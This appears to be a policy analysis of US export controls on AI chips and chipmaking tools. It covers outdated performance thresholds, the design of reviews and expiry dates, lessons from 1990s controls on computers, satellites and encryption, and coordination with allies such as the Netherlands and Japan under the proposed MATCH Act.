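Both proposals focus on decisions to relax a control. They would slow a change like the H200 decision but would not require anyone to explain why an old restriction is still worth its cost.

### When a fixed threshold reaches ordinary products

Chips improve every year, so a threshold that nobody updates gradually covers products it was never meant for. Suppose BIS draws a line at 4,800 TPP when a good but ordinary gaming card has a TPP of 3,100, roughly that of Nvidia's RTX 4080. If such cards improve by a fraction g each year, they reach the line after:

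years = ln(4,800 / 3,100) / ln(1 + g)

Measured rates of improvement vary widely. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 per cent a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit calculations. They contrast this with 36 per cent from the research group Epoch AI, which studied a wider range of AI hardware, and 23 per cent from a study that included desktop cards. Data-centre chips improve faster than consumer ones, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Individual product lines can improve more slowly still. Nvidia's RTX 5080, released a little over two years after the RTX 4080, has a TPP of about 3,600, a gain of 7 per cent a year.

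The next table assumes that each review raises the line by as much as the card has improved since the last one.

| Improvement per year | No review | Review every year | Review every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Over the line after 6.5 years | Never over | Never over |
| 23% | Over after 2.1 years | Never over | Over for 11 months in every 36 |
| 36% | Over after 1.4 years | Never over | Over for 19 months in every 36 |
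| 62% | Over after 11 months | Over for 1 month in every 12 | Over for 25 months in every 36 |

At 23 per cent a year, the card stays below the line after one year, but in three years it gains 86 per cent, which is more than its initial 55 per cent margin. If a yearly review takes six months to become a rule, the line can be up to 18 months out of date. At 36 per cent a year, the card would then cross the line even with yearly reviews, because it needs only 17 months.

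Top gaming cards already exceed the actual export-control threshold. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reports that the RTX 5090 was the second flagship in a row that Nvidia could not sell in China. Nvidia again made a slower version for that market.

The line has also caught some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer, which BIS probably did not have in mind. CPU designers have been adding circuits for AI calculations. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked more than 900 AI chip products for *A Growing Yard*. Four CPUs, including three from the company Tachyum, appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need advance notice to BIS. The researchers expected more to follow. They also expected designers to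 disable the AI circuits to get under the line, and Chinese buyers to start moving to domestic processors for fear of losing the American ones. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

Raising the line regularly also has a drawback. If it rose 23 per cent a year, it would reach about 16,600 after six years, above the TPP of the H100. A rule that followed gaming cards automatically would free the H100 for sale to China, whether or not China could make anything comparable by then. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) raised a different concern about fixed lines, which is that a growing share of the world's chips falls above them each year, giving smugglers more to divert.

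BIS could instead raise only the ceiling for cards that are not marketed for data centres and leave the main threshold unchanged. That would spare gamers with less risk, though some would remain. IAPS found that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It also cites reports of Chinese workshops refitting them for AI work. A reviewer would therefore need evidence on where the cards end up as well as how fast they are.

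### Waiting, stockpiling and lobbying

Critics of end dates say that buyers will time their purchases around them. Buyers who expect a control to end can postpone their orders and lose only time, while those who expect a control to begin, or a suspended one to return, have reason to buy early.

ASML's sales suggest how much stockpiling can occur before controls take effect. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, shortly before Dutch licensing rules blocked sales of some of its better machines there. ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders it could finally fill, so stockpiling may explain only part of it.

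Waiting does some good as well as harm, because a Chinese company that thinks it may be able to buy American chips in a year has less reason to spend that year rewriting its software to run on Huawei's. The company also goes without American chips in the meantime, which serves the control's purpose if the aim is to deny computing power now.

Renewal dates also attract lobbying, and sellers with billions at stake will be better represented than a university waiting for a licence. But companies already lobby when there is no deadline, as Nvidia did over remote access. With a public deadline, the other side at least knows when to make its case.

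A review without expiry avoids the problem of timing, because no buyer can count on the control ending. But as with the 2018 Act and the European regulation, nothing happens if the agency reviews carelessly or not at all. Congress could attach a milder penalty than expiry. For instance, if BIS failed to publish a review on time, applications could move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review until it did. BIS would then have to assess each application, but could still refuse every dangerous sale.

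Fixing the criteria in advance would leave less to argue about at each review. BIS could promise to reconsider a threshold once mass-market products came within 10 per cent of it, or once a foreign supplier was delivering a stated amount of comparable computing power. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights had such a mechanism, and its reach would have shrunk as open models improved. But Nvidia decides how fast its gaming cards are, so a trigger based on them alone would let the company move the threshold by launching a faster card. A trigger based on Huawei's output would need a reliable count, which nobody outside China has.

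### Controls as bargaining counters

The Affiliates Rule supports the complaint that end dates turn security measures into bargaining chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* interprets the phrase "absent a future extension" in the 2025 notice as a sign that the rule might continue to be used in negotiations, and the two-month extension is consistent with that interpretation. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* expects the rule's return to depend "as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy".

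In negotiations, governments also give up controls that have no end date. The letters on chip-design software had no published end date, and BIS withdrew them within five weeks as part of a truce. The Affiliates Rule could have been bargained away without a date, but the date scheduled the next round of bargaining and let China ask for something each time.

Such a trade can also be worthwhile. The suspension of China's rare-earth controls may have prevented more harm than the Affiliates Rule would have. Outsiders cannot judge, because BIS published no assessment of what the rule was denying to listed companies. A law could require that assessment before any suspension or extension. A president could still make a deal, but the security loss would be on record.

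### Investment

Short permissions make long investments riskier. Suppose a chipmaker is considering a machine that takes five years to pay for itself, but its licence covers parts and servicing for only the first year. It needs four renewals. If each has a 90 per cent chance of approval, the chance of getting all four is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). A company might well turn down a good project at those odds, even though BIS is likely to approve any particular renewal.

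When an allied company invests less in a plant, the loss is unintended harm unless Washington wants the plant to shrink. Washington partly wants that for the plants in China, where BIS refuses to support expansion, so some hesitation by Samsung or SK Hynix may be intended.

A control with no end date offers less certainty than it seems to, because BIS can change a permanent rule at any time. Companies had no notice of the Affiliates Rule and three days' notice of the limits on remote access. Late decisions do more damage than the end date itself. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes the latest extension as more time but continued uncertainty, and two months is very little for a company that has to build a system for tracing ownership and then may not need it.

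Terms of three years or more, with a decision due at least six months before the end, would remove much of this risk. They would also give a hostile buyer six months' warning of a control's return. That warning matters little for ownership screening but a lot for chips and tools, because buyers can stockpile them. A licence for parts could therefore keep its long term but cap how many a plant may stock.

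## What did review do for earlier technology controls?

The AI chip controls are too recent to show what a review procedure does over ten or fifteen years. Older American controls on high-performance computers, satellites and encryption have a longer record, and the Congressional Research Service lists all three among the exports that have caused controversy. The procedure for loosening each control was different. The president could raise the limit on computers after reporting to Congress, and could ease the encryption rules without a report. Only Congress could release satellites from their controls. The three industries also differed in size, political influence and foreign competition, so comparing them can suggest what a procedure does but cannot isolate its effect.

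### Computer limits, 1992 to 2004

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of calculating speed much like today's TPP. In 1992 it required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, which was then supercomputer speed. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones.

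*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases. The table compares the tier 3 thresholds with the ordinary machines of the time.

| Date | Licence line for tier 3 (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | 4,000 to 5,000 already widely sold, by a Stanford estimate |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military (from February 2000), 12,300 civilian | Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
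| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Intel's new Itanium server chip: 6,500 |
| 2004 | 190,000 | New desktops: 6,000 to 12,000 |

Without increases in the speed limit, computer export controls would have come to cover household computers. A fast desktop in 2004 was six times as fast as the 1996 threshold for requiring a licence to sell to a Chinese military buyer, and about 60 times as fast as the 1992 limit.

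Office computers were already exceeding the lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS in 1999. The Arms Control Association put Pentium III desktops at about 1,300 MTOPS, so a business computer with two of these chips would have exceeded the limit. That July, Clinton (1999) argued in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that keeping the old limits would hurt exports without helping security. He expected vendors to sell 5 million of the newer business computers in the following year. RFE/RL reported that 79 members of Congress had asked him to update the rules, and that the government would review them every six months instead of every two years.

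Under more frequent review, the civilian threshold rose about fifteenfold between July 1999 and January 2002, while the Intel chips in the table became only five times as fast. Officials had begun to set the threshold by what manufacturers expected to sell in machines with many processors.

### The waiting period

In 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress tried to slow these increases by adding procedures to the defence act for fiscal year 1998. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the text as later amended. A company selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. Commerce also had to inspect every such machine after delivery.

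The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a report on the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. The new threshold took effect after a waiting period, originally about 180 days. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, therefore delayed the increase to 6,500 MTOPS until early 2000, although the president had reported it to Congress in July 1999.

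The fastest common chips became roughly two to three times as fast between July 1999 and August 2000. At that pace, their speed would rise by about 46 to 67 per cent during the 180-day wait before a new limit took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, which reduced the gain to about 14 to 19 per cent. The administration had wanted a wait of one month.

The act required officials to justify each new MTOPS threshold but gave them no way to replace the measure itself. By early 2001 government auditors, a Pentagon advisory board and CSIS had all recommended dropping MTOPS, because it ignored memory speed and was a poor measure of linked computers. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the computer controls altogether but was keeping them because the act required it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements. The United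 States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, did not agree on a replacement measure until December 2005.

### Did the reports justify the increases?

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. It repeatedly found the justifications weak.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 increase in the performance threshold for computer export controls. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers below 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. GAO found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. The Stanford researchers also could not assess how China or Russia might use the machines, because the government did not collect the necessary data.

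The two agencies disagreed about the right test. Commerce asked whether officials could still track American computers once resellers were moving them around the world in large numbers, while GAO asked whether a Chinese or Russian buyer could get a comparable machine elsewhere without restriction. GAO found that American companies dominated the market and that their main rivals, in Japan and Germany, had similar controls. GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of testimony to the Senate, adds that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. An industry representative quoted in Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* said the number of foreign competitors had doubled to ten between 1998 and 1999, but that does not show that any of them took a sale.

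Commerce's test needed clearer terms. GAO could not assess the July 1999 increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

Linked computers then weakened the case for both positions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had connected uncontrolled machines into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. A low limit therefore restricted less computing power than it appeared to, though experts warned that home-made clusters were hard to run. The president's report for that increase did not mention that clusters had passed the new limit, and it covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to that speed.

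The January 2002 increase had the weakest support. It began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies, and officials predicted that ten named manufacturers would soon be selling 32-processor servers rated near 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found one that made such a machine. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, and senior officials said it lacked the resources to do so. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Pentagon's military computing needs.

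An inadequate report had no legal consequence, and the threshold increases went ahead. The Pentagon never carried out the threat assessment that GAO recommended in 1998. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (June 2006) still found that the latest report did not fully address the act's requirements.

### What the increases saved and what they risked

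The 1996 change spared companies a lot of paperwork. Commerce approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, although GAO cautions that other factors may have contributed to the fall. Later increases in the performance threshold kept ordinary business machines out of the licensing system.

The last increase saved much less. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one. China was also a small market, buying $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 per cent of the industry's exports. The limits had already risen by then, so that figure does not measure their earlier cost, but it suggests that manufacturers had more to gain from future Chinese sales than from current ones.

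Some of the computers went to weapons programmes. A Russian nuclear laboratory illegally received 17 American computers after the 1996 change, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. A Chinese military research institute obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, and it was later returned. The House Select Committee (1999) judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but added that designing a warhead did not require them. In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that such computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a test ban forced it to rely on simulation.

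It is unclear whether stricter limits would have prevented much. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 overdue inspections, including some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. Inspections could confirm a computer's location but not what it was calculating.

### Satellites, 1999 to 2014

In 1998 the House began investigating whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed know-how to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. That autumn Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods, effective 15 March 1999. The president can normally move goods off that list, but Congress removed that power for satellites, so only another act of Congress could reverse the decision.

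The munitions rules still apply to a part after it is built into something else. A European satellite with one listed American component needed American permission for export, and Washington in effect stopped approving launches from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space responded by offering satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005. Its successor stopped offering them in 2013 after a dispute over whether some of their American parts had needed State Department licences.

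Industry groups and members of Congress quoted large losses of market share. In one widely used comparison, the American share of satellite exports fell from about 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. In another, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008. The export figure leaves out satellites built for American operators, who had less reason to avoid American suppliers, and it starts four years before the rule. Shares also swing sharply in such a small market. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each contract is five percentage points of market share.

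Dollar estimates also differ. A 2007 Commerce Department survey of space companies put lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in 2012 that lost market share had cost manufacturers about $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or around $2 billion a year. The survey relied on companies to identify sales they had lost because of the rule, so it could miss customers who never asked for a bid. The association counted the fall in market share as the loss, so its figure includes sales that European companies would have won anyway.

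The rule probably caused a substantial loss, but less than the fall in market share suggests. Alcatel's line of satellites without American parts is direct evidence of that loss, since customers had little other reason to want them. But European manufacturers were already improving, and orders fell when the telecoms boom ended after 2000. No published estimate convincingly separates the rule's effect from these other causes.

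Correcting the control took more than 15 years. In 2009 Congress asked the Pentagon and the State Department to assess the risks of easing it. Their final report, in April 2012, concluded that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming security. Congress returned the president's authority in January 2013, and most items moved to Commerce control in November 2014. The ban on exports to China stayed. This suggests Congress could have met its main security aim from the start with a much narrower rule that kept strict limits on China and Chinese launches but eased sales to allies.

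### Encryption, 1992 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States controlled most of it as a munition until the end of 1996. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

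Faster computers soon made both lengths unsafe. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In this case, growth in computing power made the products that companies could freely export too weak to protect customers, rather than pushing harmless products over the control threshold.

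Estimates of lost sales varied widely. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars a year. A group of computer manufacturers warned of losses of up to $60 billion by 2000. The committee's figure was a minimum, while the manufacturers counted whole computer systems that customers might refuse to buy because the security was weak. Their forecast depended on how many customers would refuse, and nobody could test it before the rules changed.

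President Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce control in late 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build systems that would let the government recover keys. The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries, after a single technical review. The president could make these changes without a new law, but he was under pressure to loosen the controls. Members of Congress had proposed bills to end the limits, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

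The limits probably helped American intelligence agencies read some foreign communications for several years, but the value of that access is secret. The change in 2000 gave up most of that access, though the technical review still let officials see how products worked. The limits also left security weaknesses that outlasted them and exposed American users too. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use the weak "export-grade" keys that programmers had added in the 1990s.

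### How the review procedures compare

| | Computers | Satellites | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could loosen the control | President, after a report to Congress | Congress | President |
| Time to correct it | Usually two to six months per increase | 15 years and 8 months | About 8 years from the 40-bit limit |
| Study beforehand | Required each time, repeatedly incomplete | Joint Pentagon and State Department report | National Research Council study in 1996 |

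The computer procedure adjusted the limit quickly but gave Congress little reliable information about security. The satellite control got a fuller official assessment, but only 13 years after Congress imposed it. Review can be both quick and careful, because Commerce could have checked ten manufacturers' plans in a few weeks, as GAO's auditors later did. Commerce did not check them, and the act imposed no penalty for failing to do so.

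Like the 1998 defence act, the AI OVERWATCH Act includes a waiting period, a 30-day congressional review of certain chip sales. The history of computer export controls suggests that a waiting period alone would delay these sales without producing a good account of their risks.

### Where AI chips differ

The closest similarity between AI chips and the earlier computers is the fast growth in their performance. Gaming cards have reached the AI chip threshold much as office computers reached the 1996 line. But a review that follows the mass market can also lift controls on machines with serious military uses, as the 98 per cent figure for 2002 shows. AI developers also link many chips into clusters, which is another parallel. The old rules licensed computers one at a time, whereas the November 2026 rule adds up the computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese customers. That closes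 part of the gap GAO found in 2000, provided the seller knows who the customers are.

Programmers in dozens of countries could write encryption software, and many manufacturers could build a fast computer from Intel chips, but only a few companies design leading AI chips, and most of them rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer. Other suppliers are therefore slower to replace American sales, so the encryption case probably overstates how quickly a chip control would fail. Computers in 1998 are a better guide, because American companies and a few foreign rivals subject to similar controls then dominated sales of the fastest machines.

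US authority over foreign-made AI chips depends on the use of American tools and software in the factory, much as the satellite rule depended on American parts. Alcatel took about six years to bring a satellite with almost no American parts into service. Replacing American chipmaking tools would probably take longer, because a factory needs many kinds of them and each has few suppliers. But the chip rules give buyers a reason to start, as the satellite rule did. An early review that lifted controls on the most easily replaced parts would weaken that incentive, though it would also help factories that the United States wants to restrict.

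Reviews of export controls now involve much larger quantities of goods than in the 1990s. Raising the computer limit in 2002 affected machines that had drawn 16 licence applications in a year, whereas companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips in the six months to May 2026. A review today could therefore release far more computing power if it is mistaken, or block far more trade if it is late.

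Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A fixed amount of computing power is therefore a shrinking share of what the leaders use, which favours lifting controls on older chips if the aim is to keep China behind. But American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than a Pentium III desktop. If officials are worried about a particular military use, computers powerful enough for it remain a risk after faster machines appear.

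## Does acting with trading partners lower the cost?

Alcatel could offer satellites for launch on Chinese rockets because France had not adopted the American restrictions. If France had adopted them, customers would have had less reason to leave American manufacturers. That is the argument for coordination, in which a government persuades its trading partners to control the same products. But negotiating takes time, and the agreed rule may be weaker than the one a country would have written alone.

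### What backfill does to the cost

When foreign suppliers replace the sales a control has stopped, the exporter loses as much as before but the control denies less. Product B, the hypothetical product from the earlier test, has sales of $2 billion, 60 per cent of them to worrying users. With no foreign competition, a ban costs the exporter $0.67 of harmless sales for every dollar of sales it denies to worrying users. If foreign suppliers replace half the sales to each group, the exporter still loses $0.8 billion of harmless sales, but the ban denies worrying users only $0.6 billion, so the cost per dollar denied doubles to $1.33.

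Worrying users now spend the other $0.6 billion with the foreign suppliers. Those lost orders are a collateral cost too, and including them raises the figure to $2.33. If s is the share of sales that goes to worrying users and b is the share that foreign suppliers replace:

collateral loss per dollar denied = 1 / (s × (1 − b)) − 1

| Share replaced by foreign suppliers | Denied to worrying users | Harmless sales lost | Harmless sales lost per dollar denied | Including replaced sales to worrying users |
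|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 50% | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.33 | $2.33 |
| 90% | $0.12 billion | $0.8 billion | $6.67 | $15.67 |

If the foreign suppliers' governments adopt the same ban, the exporter's cost falls back to $0.67 per dollar denied. Harmless buyers do worse, because they lose the $0.4 billion of purchases they had managed to keep by turning to foreign suppliers. Counting buyers everywhere, the one-country ban stopped $0.6 billion of worrying purchases and $0.4 billion of harmless ones, while the joint ban stops $1.2 billion and $0.8 billion, the same ratio. Coordination makes the control twice as effective, but only a narrower scope spares harmless buyers. The foreign suppliers also give up $1 billion of new business, so their governments need a reason to agree.

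ITIF projects that after a full break with China, South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would make about four fifths of the sales that replace American ones. The United States might persuade these companies' governments to adopt similar controls, but no agreement with allies could prevent the gains that ITIF projects for Chinese companies.

### Chipmaking tools after October 2022

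Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and makes about 90 per cent of the next most advanced type, immersion machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Immersion machines print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light that passes through a layer of water. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make the tools that add and remove thin layers of material on a chip, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them.

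The Dutch government had blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, but in October 2022 the United States restricted a much wider range of tools on its own. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) quotes an American official who said at the time that such controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023. Japan's new controls took effect that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licenses for the best immersion machines in September.

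ASML's sales to China rose sharply in the meantime.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Machines |
| 2024 | 40% | Machines |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All sales, including servicing |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | All sales, including servicing |

The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2026 come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and the figure for 2025 comes from Zhang's (2026) *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of goods and services to China in 2024. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose similarly, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40 per cent in the following year.

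Most of the rise in these numbers probably had causes other than backfill. No American company makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML's extra sales did not replace American ones. Applied Materials reported that China's share of its sales had risen to more than 40 per cent in early 2024, which would be odd if Chinese factories were replacing American suppliers. Chinese chipmakers were buying from everyone, partly to build factories for ordinary chips and partly to stock up before the rules tightened.

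The New York Fed study provides better evidence. It found that allied suppliers of the listed Chinese companies gained revenue relative to similar firms. Crosignani and colleagues note that the Dutch government restricted ASML, their example of such a supplier, only years later and under heavy American pressure. This gain and the rise in foreign toolmakers' exports that the European Commission researchers found make some backfill likely, though neither study estimates b for tools.

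Chinese toolmakers also fill the gap when foreign suppliers stop selling to China. Their share of chipmaking-tool sales there rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate from the broker Bernstein cited by Hindustan Times. Agreement among allies cannot stop those sales, and it gives Chinese toolmakers more customers by removing foreign competitors.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and smaller groups

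Countries have traditionally coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members must all agree before a product is added to its shared lists. Russia is a member, so it can block any addition, and Western officials have complained of such obstruction since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The process was slow even before the war. For example, there was a long wait for a new measure of computer speed.

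Members of the Arrangement agree on a control list, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so two countries can control the same machine and one can still sell it. The founding text says the Arrangement is not directed against any state, while the American chip controls are aimed mainly at China. Allen and Goldston conclude that the existing groups are not flexible or fast enough for controls of this kind.

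A small group can move faster because fewer governments have to agree. Three governments reached the January 2023 deal about three months after the American rule. They never published its terms, and each then wrote its own regulations, so companies and legislators could not check whether all three had kept to the deal. Japan covered a broad range of tools, but the Dutch rule of 2023 covered only the more advanced immersion machines. The Netherlands did not require licences for older models and some measuring equipment until September 2024, almost two years after the American rule.

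The United States had filled part of that gap by requiring American licences for two of the older Dutch machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. When the Dutch government extended its rules in 2024, ASML told shareholders it would apply for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, cites this as proof that pressure on allies works when they have room to respond.

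### What allies can legally do

American officials have sometimes had to ask allies for controls that those allies' laws did not clearly allow. Allen and Goldston, in their work for CSIS, examined the export laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They looked at controls on products, buyers and uses, and on services, such as repair, that a country's citizens and companies provide.

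Researchers have found that allies often have no equivalent to the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. But allies can generally control at least some advanced chips and tools that the international lists leave out. So when an ally does not match an American control, the reason is often that it is unwilling or lacks enforcement staff, and changing its law would not be enough.

Controls on services are harder to align. In October 2022 BIS told American citizens and companies that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they supplied no controlled goods. It argued that such help could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, the traditional legal ground for controlling services. This argument was new, and an ally that does not accept it may have no ready way to copy the rule.

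The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. These foreign competitors backfill the service work that the American firms must give up, which also keeps machines running that the American rule was meant to slow down.

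### The December 2024 exemptions

In December 2024 BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools and included a way to avoid them. One rule covers the most sensitive foreign-made tools when they go to China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a longer list of tools going to Chinese companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List. Both rely on BIS's presumption that any machine containing a chip has American content.

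The first rule exempts exports from a list of countries and from any other country that has adopted equivalent controls, provided that the exporter has no parent company in China or another embargoed country. The second generally exempts the listed countries too. Japan and the Netherlands are on the list, but South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the listed governments belong to the international control groups and have the legal power to control the tools.

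Under the exemption, a Dutch exporter can usually deal with one licensing authority when it might otherwise have faced two. A Korean company needs an American licence to ship certain tools to a designated Chinese factory unless its own government controls those tools in the same way, while a Japanese competitor does not need one. The exemption rewards governments for writing their own rules and spares BIS from reviewing sales that an ally is already reviewing.

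An exempt company can still win an order if its own government is more lenient. BIS allowed for this in its licensing policy for the marked companies. If a foreign-made product outside the American requirement does the same job, BIS will generally judge the licence application case by case. This small test of foreign availability lets BIS approve a sale when refusing it would only pass the order to a competitor, but does not require it to.

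### Waiting, going first and compelling

Chinese companies bought chipmaking machines while the diplomacy went on. AEI estimates that they bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. An estimate in Hindustan Times puts the number of deep ultraviolet machines in Chinese factories at 340 or more, over double the number at the end of 2023. Dutch law allowed these sales, and many of the machines make ordinary chips. But a chipmaker can expose the same layer of a chip several times to draw finer lines than the machine was designed for, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors for Huawei this way.

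Waiting for agreement would have delayed the American control too, and Chinese companies could have stockpiled American tools as well as Dutch ones. Acting first avoided that but gave foreign competitors a head start of at least nine months. It may also have helped the negotiations, since Washington was asking allies to accept losses that its own companies were already bearing.

Compelling allies takes less time but has drawbacks. The Chinese government may retaliate against the ally, and Allen and Goldston report that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the controls. Compulsion also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their products, as Alcatel did. ASML would find that much harder than Alcatel did, because its light sources come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary, and its machines contain many chips.

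An ally that resents a control may also enforce it less carefully. BIS can fine ASML, but it depends on Dutch officials for customs checks and inspections in the Netherlands. A government can blame Washington for a rule imposed from abroad, but it has to defend a rule it wrote itself to its voters and companies.

### The 2026 dispute over older lithography machines

Congress is now deciding how long allies should have to agree. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act), which would bar sales of immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would also restrict equipment, parts and servicing for plants tied to five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC). Legislators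 dropped a similar nationwide ban on one type of etching tool.

The Senate version gives the administration 150 days after enactment to get allies to adopt matching controls, and allows one extension of up to 90 days. If an ally has not adopted them by then, and officials certify that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would harm security, the Commerce Department must impose the controls on the ally's companies. The House version sets a single limit of 240 days and does not let officials accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect. If the president signed the Senate version on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension.

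By early December the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the leaders softened the part on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

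#### Would it deny much?

AEI supports the bill and bases its case on what the existing machines can do. An immersion machine that runs without stopping at 275 wafers an hour makes about 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 machines make 216 million. At about 100 exposures for each wafer of 7-nanometre chips, that is roughly 2.2 million wafers. AEI expects Huawei to need 1.6 million AI dies (the pieces of silicon inside its processors) in 2026. If 60 large dies fit on a wafer and only a fifth of them work, Huawei needs:

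1,600,000 / (60 × 0.2) ≈ 133,000 wafers

That is about 6 per cent of the theoretical capacity of the machines bought in 2024 alone. Real factories stop for maintenance and make other products, so the true share is higher. Even so, China already has far more of these machines than Huawei's AI chips require, which weakens the case for the ban on new sales. A shortage of memory or a low share of working chips is more likely to limit Huawei's output.

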